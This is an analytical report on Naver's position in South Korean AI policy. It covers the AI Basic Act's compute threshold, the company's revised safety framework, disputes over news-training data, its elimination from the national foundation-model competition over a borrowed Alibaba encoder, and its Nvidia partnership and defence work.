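Parameters are the numbers that a model adjusts during training, and tokens are the units of text it learns from. A "dense" model, which uses all its parameters for every token, performs roughly two operations per parameter to make each prediction and four more to calculate how to improve it. A dense model with 500 billion parameters therefore needs about 3 × 10¹² operations per token and reaches the threshold after about 33 trillion tokens. One with 32 billion parameters, the size of Naver's HyperCLOVA X 32B Think, would need about 520 trillion tokens.

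A mixture-of-experts model needs more training text to reach the threshold than a dense model of the same total size, because it sends each token through only a few of its sub-networks and only the parameters in use count towards the compute. A model with 500 billion parameters that uses 50 billion at a time reaches the threshold after about 333 trillion tokens, ten times as many as the dense version. A company can therefore build a very large model and stay well below the threshold.

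The duties apply only to systems that meet the decree's conditions on technology and risk as well as compute. Article 32 could later apply to Naver if it trains much larger models in the data centre it is planning with Nvidia.

### Naver's own safety rules

Naver published its first AI Safety Framework on 17 June 2024, before the Act existed, and presented it as part of building a secure "sovereign AI ecosystem" (NAVER, 2024). The framework covered two dangers, misuse (such as help with biochemical weapons) and loss of control, which Naver defined as AI causing "severe disempowerment of the human species". Naver aimed to evaluate its most capable models for loss of control every three months, or sooner if their performance rose sixfold. It also said it would not deploy special-purpose systems that needed strong safeguards.

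Version 2.0 came out in July 2026 and is mostly about services. At the launch, Naver's AI safety policy leader, Song Dae-seop, said the question was now how to run services that combine several models and serve tens of millions of people, according to Lee So-hyun (2026) in *Naver Overhauls AI Safety Framework*. Naver now sorts services by field, how widely people use them and how much harm they could do. It takes the most sensitive group, the "special domain", directly from the Act's definition of high-impact AI. If such a service could have serious effects, Naver assesses it before launch and keeps testing it afterwards. Naver also promises easily recognisable notices where realistic AI output might mislead people, which is close to what Article 31 requires.

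The new version is more helpful to ordinary users because it covers the products they use and adds a dedicated AI Safety Center, with the board making final decisions. But Naver's written commitments on the most extreme risks are now weaker, since the new version no longer sets out the loss-of-control category, the three-month schedule or the explicit rule against deployment. The two versions are not fully comparable, though, because "special purpose" in 2024 included weapons, while "special domain" in 2026 covers fields such as health care and lending. The new version also omits the phrase "sovereign AI", and Naver gives the growing mix of in-house and outside models as one reason for the revision.

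### Training data and the newspapers

A duty to disclose training data could burden Naver more than labelling does. The Act has no general requirement for developers to publish what they trained a model on. Asia Business Daily reported in April 2025 that failing to reveal data sources could lead to an investigation. If so, the investigation would have to rest on a narrower duty, such as operators' duty to provide explanations for high-impact AI.

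That same month the Newspaper Association complained to the Fair Trade Commission that Naver had trained HyperCLOVA and HyperCLOVA X on news articles without permission. It wanted transparency and fair compensation, according to the OECD's *Naver Faces Investigation for Unauthorized AI News Data Usage* (2025). Three broadcasters, KBS, MBC and SBS, have also sued Naver for copyright infringement. Naver argues that its existing content agreements allowed the use (OECD, 2025, *Korean Broadcasters Sue Naver Over Alleged Unauthorized AI Training on News Content*).

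Ha had defended Naver's use of its customers' writing in a similar way at a parliamentary audit in October 2024. At the time, people signing up for Naver had to accept AI training on their blog and forum posts. Asia Business Daily's *Naver "Under Review for Changes" on Mandatory Agreement* reports that he said Google took legal risks whereas Naver got clear consent, but that Naver was reviewing the terms. Consent is weak when people must give it to open an account, and it does not cover articles that belong to publishers.

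A disclosure rule would make it easier for publishers to prove which articles Naver used and to ask for payment. Naver benefits from the absence of such a rule, though there is no evidence that it lobbied against one. In its November 2025 plan for AI regulation, the government promised guidelines on when training counts as fair use under copyright law. Those guidelines could matter more to Naver and the publishers than anything in the AI Basic Act.

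### Ha Jung-woo in government

Ha has since left Naver and now helps direct the government's AI legislation. As standing vice chairman of the National AI Strategy Committee, he chaired a meeting on 6 November 2026 that adopted principles for future AI laws. The committee had counted 477 bills mentioning AI in about 29 months, compared with 170 in the previous four-year parliament. Kim (2026), in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선* (roughly, "AI legislation: amending existing laws comes first"), reports that under the principles, ministries should amend the AI Basic Act or other existing laws before proposing new ones, and clarify companies' duties rather than add to them. The committee still wants quick legislation if AI misuse threatens lives or basic rights and existing law is inadequate.

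In 2024 Ha doubted that an all-encompassing act was worth the effort. Now that South Korea has one, he wants ministries to build on it so that companies can plan and the public can feel safe (Electronic Times). These positions are compatible, since he could oppose spending years on a basic law and still prefer one law to hundreds.

The preference for clarity suits Naver, but K-Internet, start-ups and lawyers had also asked for clearer rules. The committee also left open the possibility of a separate law on AI data centres, which Choi had said in Gyeongju should face looser rules. There is no public evidence that Ha acted for his former employer on either point.

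## Government support and Naver's own record

Naver has received less government support than its prominence in the sovereign AI debate might suggest. It lost its place in the government's main AI competition in January 2026 because its model contained a component trained by the Chinese company Alibaba. In September it won a smaller project on cybersecurity. Its private deals with Nvidia and Brookfield are far larger and tie it more closely to foreign chips, money and models.

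### What Naver asked for and what it got

Naver's requests have become more specific. In February 2025 Choi asked legislators to promote the industry, and by October she was asking for tax incentives and looser siting rules for data centres. In September 2026 Naver Cloud asked the armed forces for better access to data and a different kind of contract.

Open Net (2025), a South Korean digital rights group, reports that companies twice declined to bid on the government's tender for a national AI data centre. They objected to a site outside the capital region and to pricing rules meant to subsidise smaller developers.

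| Date | Type | What Naver got | Reported amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 to January 2026 | State development project | One of five places in the foundation model competition | None |
| July 2026 | Private investment | Money from Nvidia and Brookfield for its Sejong data centre | Up to US$10 billion |
| September 2026 | State-funded chips | Computing for a cybersecurity model | Up to 256 Nvidia B200 processors for 10 months |
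| By September 2026 | Defence procurement | A supplier's role in a command-and-control project | None |
| By September 2026 | Public-sector customer | Work with the Bank of Korea on an AI platform | None |

No cash grant to Naver appears to be on the public record. The government did not fund the July investment either, although the companies announced it during President Lee Jae-myung's visit to San Francisco.

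The ministry has not put a price on the chips for the cybersecurity model. Ahn Se-jun (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억* (roughly, "120 billion won in GPU support for three 'national AI' teams"), reports that the ministry expects to spend some 40 billion won per team on six months of rented processors, apparently about 1,000 for each of the competition's remaining teams. At that rate, a rough estimate for Naver's 256 processors is about 17 billion won, or US$11 million. Nvidia's investment is roughly ninety times as large.

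### The competition for a national model

In August 2025 the science ministry chose five teams, led by Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage and NC AI, for its independent foundation model project. It wanted South Korea to have a fallback if US or Chinese companies suddenly raised prices or withdrew licences. The target was 95 percent of the performance of leading global models. The ministry would provide processors and data, cut the field to two teams by the end of 2026 and support those two through 2027.

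The call for proposals required a domestic model, with the team doing everything from design to pre-training, the first phase of training, when a model learns from vast amounts of data. Foreign models that had been fine-tuned, meaning trained further for a new purpose, did not qualify. The model also had to be free of licensing problems with other companies' models.

The teams presented their models on 30 December 2025, and the ministry then scored them out of 100. Digital Today sets out the scheme:

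- Benchmarks counted for 40 points. They included 13 common international tests, tests by a state agency, and comparisons with a leading foreign model that each team had set as its target.
- Ten outside experts awarded up to 35 points after studying technical reports and training logs.
- Another 25 points came from 49 expert users, including start-up chiefs, who judged how useful the models were and what they cost to run.

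The ministry announced the results on 15 January 2026. LG led with 90.2 points against an average of 79.7, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Fate Determined by Originality Criteria* (2026). On points alone, Naver would have advanced and only NC AI would have been eliminated. But Naver did not satisfy the ministry that its model was independent, which every team had to do regardless of its score.

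The ministry looked at independence in technical, policy and ethical terms. Teams could use open-source designs but had to reset the model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) and train them themselves. South Korea had to be able to develop and run the model without outside interference. Teams also had to respect licences and credit sources.

### The encoder from Alibaba

The problem was an encoder, the part that turns images or sound into numbers a language model can process. In early January, people who compared the weights of Naver's vision encoder with those of Alibaba's Qwen reported a very close match. Two encoders trained separately from random starting values would be very unlikely to match so closely.

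Naver admitted using Alibaba's encoder but denied that it lacked the skill to build one. In The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Also Faces Controversy Over 'Independent AI Project' Eligibility*, the company called the choice "a high-level engineering decision" and said it made the whole system more stable. It compared the encoder to an optic nerve and the foundation model to a brain. It also said that a company must develop generative AI itself, but that encoders need no retraining. On 7 January a Naver Cloud representative said the company could later switch to its own encoder.

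The ministry confirmed that this was why Naver was eliminated. Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project* (2026) has a transcript of the briefing, at which Second Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung said that Naver had used an open model's weights unchanged in its "video and audio encoders". The press reports about a vision encoder were therefore right, but the ministry's objection also covered audio. Ryu said that external encoders were common in development, and that the problem was using the weights "in a frozen state", without updating them.

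Naver's own account differs on that point. *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* says the vision encoder stayed unfrozen throughout training so it could learn Korean landmarks, cultural items and dense Korean text. That model handles text and images, while the audio encoder belongs to *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni*, so Ryu may have been talking about both models. The disagreement probably made no difference to the result, because training Alibaba's weights further without first resetting them would still have broken the rules.

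Naver also told the ministry that it had its own encoders and that the borrowed one was a small part of the system. Ryu said this came too late to count, and that as far as he knew Naver had not asked about encoders beforehand. Upstage and SK Telecom also drew criticism for how they credited other people's work, but the experts treated that as an ethical lapse and let them advance.

Naver had some reason to feel unfairly treated. A week before the decision, a ministry official had told The Asia Business Daily, for its article *Controversy Over 'From Scratch' Standards for Proprietary AI Models*, that there were no specific criteria for "from scratch". Ryu later promised clearer criteria that would score teams on how much of the training they do themselves. Still, the call had asked for independent work from design to pre-training, and a borrowed encoder was an obvious risk. Choi Byung-ho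 of Korea University's AI research institute thought Naver had the ability but had submitted the wrong kind of model.

### Which parts have to be home-grown?

A model like Naver's cuts an image into small patches, and its encoder turns each patch into a list of numbers. An adapter then converts these lists into the format the language model uses for words, so the model can process images and text together. A team that copies only the design of one of these parts still has to train it from scratch. If the team also keeps the original weights, it is reusing training that someone else did.

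Nobody seems to have disputed that Naver trained its own language model. Critics argued that an encoder determines which details of an image matter, as well as passing signals along. Industry sources put the encoder's share of the model's parameters at about 12 percent. That may be too high, because the encoder Naver built later has 637 million parameters, about 2 percent of a 32-billion-parameter model.

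Digital Today's *From scratch debate shakes Korea's sovereign AI foundation model project* quotes two professors on opposite sides. Lee Seong-yeop of Korea University found the decision predictable because the government wanted models for core national infrastructure. Lee Kyung-jeon of Kyung Hee University thought a company need not build everything from scratch if it has the legal right and practical ability to modify and run the model.

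Lee Kyung-jeon has the better argument if the aim is security of supply. Naver already had a copy of the encoder and could replace it, so Alibaba had little power over the company beyond the terms of the licence. But the project was also meant to show that Korean teams could do the training themselves, and using a borrowed encoder does not show that they can. The ministry's decision was strict but consistent with its rules.

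The ministry opened a call for one more team, so Naver could have tried again. In The Asia Business Daily's view, Naver would qualify if it used only its own encoder. By 18 January, Naver Cloud, NC AI and Kakao had all declined. According to The Financial News' *Backlash after 'Team Korea AI' loses in first round* (2026), many in the industry thought the risks outweighed the benefits, and a second public failure would have been embarrassing.

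Motif Technologies took the vacant place but was eliminated in August. Choi, Ahn and Seo (2026) report in *과기정통부, 독파모 세부점수 공개* (roughly, "Science ministry publishes detailed scores") that SK Telecom scored 70.6 points, Upstage 69.9, LG 69.0 and Motif 65.8, although Motif had the best benchmark results. Officials said then that they were seriously considering a complete overhaul of the project (Money Today, 2026). Naver therefore missed out on a good deal of free computing, but the project did not offer a settled route to becoming the national supplier.

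### Naver builds its own encoder

In June 2026 Naver released HyperCLOVA X SEED 4B, a small model that handles images, video, sound and text with its own vision and audio encoders. Naver trained the vision encoder from scratch on images with Korean and English text, then improved it by connecting it to a temporary language model. It used about 1,000 hours of recorded speech for the audio encoder.

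Naver's *Seeing and hearing the field for ourselves* (2026) reports that the new model beat the older 8B Omni, which is twice its size, on every test in the comparison. The biggest gain, 51.7 points on a visual maths test, is weak evidence about the encoder because Naver also trained the model extensively in step-by-step reasoning. Smaller gains in reading documents and charts are better evidence. Alibaba's model of the same size still scored higher, 46.1 to 42.2, on a test that requires listening to speakers in a video.

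So Naver could build the missing part within about five months of its exit. It also changed its argument from January, when it had said encoders need no retraining. It now told military customers they could trust a model only if it was "built on your own technology rather than borrowed". Yet about two weeks before saying this, it had announced plans to improve HyperCLOVA X with Nvidia's models.

### Nvidia and Brookfield

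Lee Hae-jin and Choi met Jensen Huang at Nvidia's headquarters on 25 June 2024 to discuss sovereign AI. At the time, Nvidia supplied the hardware and Naver knew how to build large models, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver's Lee Hae-jin and Nvidia's Jensen Huang Met in the US*.

Two years later, in June 2026, Naver said it would also use Nemotron, Nvidia's family of open models, to improve HyperCLOVA X, and would join Nvidia's coalition for developing such models. It planned to use Cosmos, Nvidia's software for simulating the physical world, to build virtual versions of cities and robot workplaces.

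The July agreement raised the first stage of the Sejong project from 55 to 200 megawatts. NAVER (2026) describes a US$10 billion plan in which Brookfield will provide up to US$9 billion as the only capital partner, Nvidia will invest US$1 billion and Naver will cover the rest. If Brookfield provides the maximum, Naver will pay almost nothing. The "sovereign AI factory" will serve American AI companies as well as Korean ones.

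In the same announcement, Naver said future HyperCLOVA X models would "be based on" Nemotron 3 Ultra, combined with Naver's own data and training expertise. If that means starting from Nvidia's trained weights, these models would fail the ministry's January test more clearly than the Alibaba encoder did, because Naver would be borrowing the language model itself.

Naver justifies the partnership by arguing that no company can provide everything sovereign AI needs, from processors and power to data and working services. Starting from a strong open model could also save a lot of computing power, which Naver could use for Korean data instead.

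The critics accept that Naver may benefit, but worry about its position in a few years. An industry insider told ZDNet Korea in June that Naver was "ultimately an Nvidia customer" and that its own model-building skills could weaken. The insider also asked who would own the weights and have the right to use them if Naver trained a model on top of Nvidia's. A second insider thought South Korea should consider what Nvidia would expect in return.

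Ownership of the weights looks like the more urgent problem. If the terms limit what Naver may do with its improved version, Naver cannot offer customers full control of it.

### Where Naver is independent

*HyperCLOVA X*, an undated promotional text on the European Commission's Futurium platform, defines sovereign AI as infrastructure and models that a country or company can "fully own and control". Naver does not meet that standard, but it comes closer in some layers than in others.

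Its weakest layer is chips. The Sejong expansion relies on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin processors.

Naver is stronger in data centres and cloud services, because it runs both itself. However, the expansion follows Nvidia's design, and Lee calls the deal with Brookfield an "infrastructure supply agreement", which may mean that Brookfield will own some of the equipment. Control of the cloud also lets Naver sell other companies' models while keeping customers' data in South Korea. For example, it offers factories AI from the French developer Mistral on this basis.

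Naver's Korean data is probably its best asset, since foreign competitors can't easily copy years of searches, reviews and blog posts. However, publishers and broadcasters dispute its right to some of the data it used. Naver also controls the services through which it offers its models to Korean users.

Models are the hardest layer to judge. Naver trained its own language model and now has its own encoders, but it adapted its tokenizer from an open-source one designed mainly for English, and it plans to use Nvidia's Nemotron. This is still independence in the loose sense that Naver Cloud's Bae Sung-jun uses, as long as decisions stay in South Korea. But Nvidia now supplies the chips, the data centre design, a possible base model and some of the capital, so a dispute with it could affect several layers at once.

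### Cybersecurity and defence

On 3 September 2026 the science ministry chose a Naver Cloud consortium to build a foundation model for cybersecurity. The Korea Herald's *Naver Cloud selected for govt.-backed cybersecurity AI model project* (2026) reports that the consortium beat a group led by SK Telecom, the leader in the foundation model competition, with high marks for its partners, technology and strategy. Its 32 members include LG CNS and LG Uplus. The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud consortium to develop sovereign AI model for cybersecurity* (2026) also lists the nuclear power operator and the Financial Security Institute. These members might use the model as well as help build it.

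The award shows that Naver could still get state work after the January decision, but the ministry may not have changed its mind about borrowed weights. Neither newspaper mentions whether the new model must be built from scratch.

Naver Cloud set up a defence team in early June. It wants to supply the whole system, from models and cloud services to small data centres that keep working on ships or at frontline bases when the network fails. It plans to place its engineers with military units, as the US company Palantir does. Nam Hyuk-woo (2026), in *독파모 그 후* (roughly, "After the independent model project"), reports that Naver Cloud is developing a model with the aircraft maker Korea Aerospace Industries. In the defence ministry's command-and-control project, Hanwha Systems handles integration and Naver Cloud supplies AI models and data platforms.

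Naver made its procurement requests at a seminar for defence officials on 18 September. Yu Kyung-bum, who runs its defence business, called sovereign AI a condition of survival in defence, according to iNews24. He argued that companies struggle to get real military data and that weapons procurement takes years, while AI models change within months. He plans for Naver to build a half-finished model from public and unclassified data, then move it into the military's closed network, where Naver's engineers would finish it with classified data. He suggested starting with logistics, education and administration, where data already exists and results are easy to measure.

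Yu also wants the military to pay by subscription instead of commissioning one system at a time. That makes sense for software that needs constant updates, but it would give Naver steady income and leave the military dependent on the company. A subscription would fit Naver's promise of military control only if the armed forces kept a working copy of each model and the right to have someone else modify it.

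Some of the technology is still at an early stage. Sung Nak-ho, Naver Cloud's head of AI technology, showed a simulation in which AI controlled a drone's route and movements, and said tests on real aircraft were going well. He did not identify the aircraft or the organisation running the tests, or give a schedule.

### The model strategy in October 2026

By October Naver had divided its AI work between its headquarters lab and Naver Cloud. The lab studies longer-term technology, especially world models, which predict how surroundings change when a robot or vehicle acts. Naver Cloud builds specialised models for defence, security and manufacturing, according to ZDNet Korea.

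Naver is still developing its general model, HyperCLOVA X, and increasing its size, according to a company representative, who called it the base for Naver's other work. A version designed for search runs AI Tab, a search service that has passed 10 million users.

ZDNet Korea describes this continuing work as improving a model built from scratch, which is hard to reconcile with July's announcement about Nemotron. Naver may be developing two lines of models, one of its own and one built on Nvidia's. That would be a sensible hedge, but a ministry or bank that chooses HyperCLOVA X because it is Korean would need to know which one it is buying.
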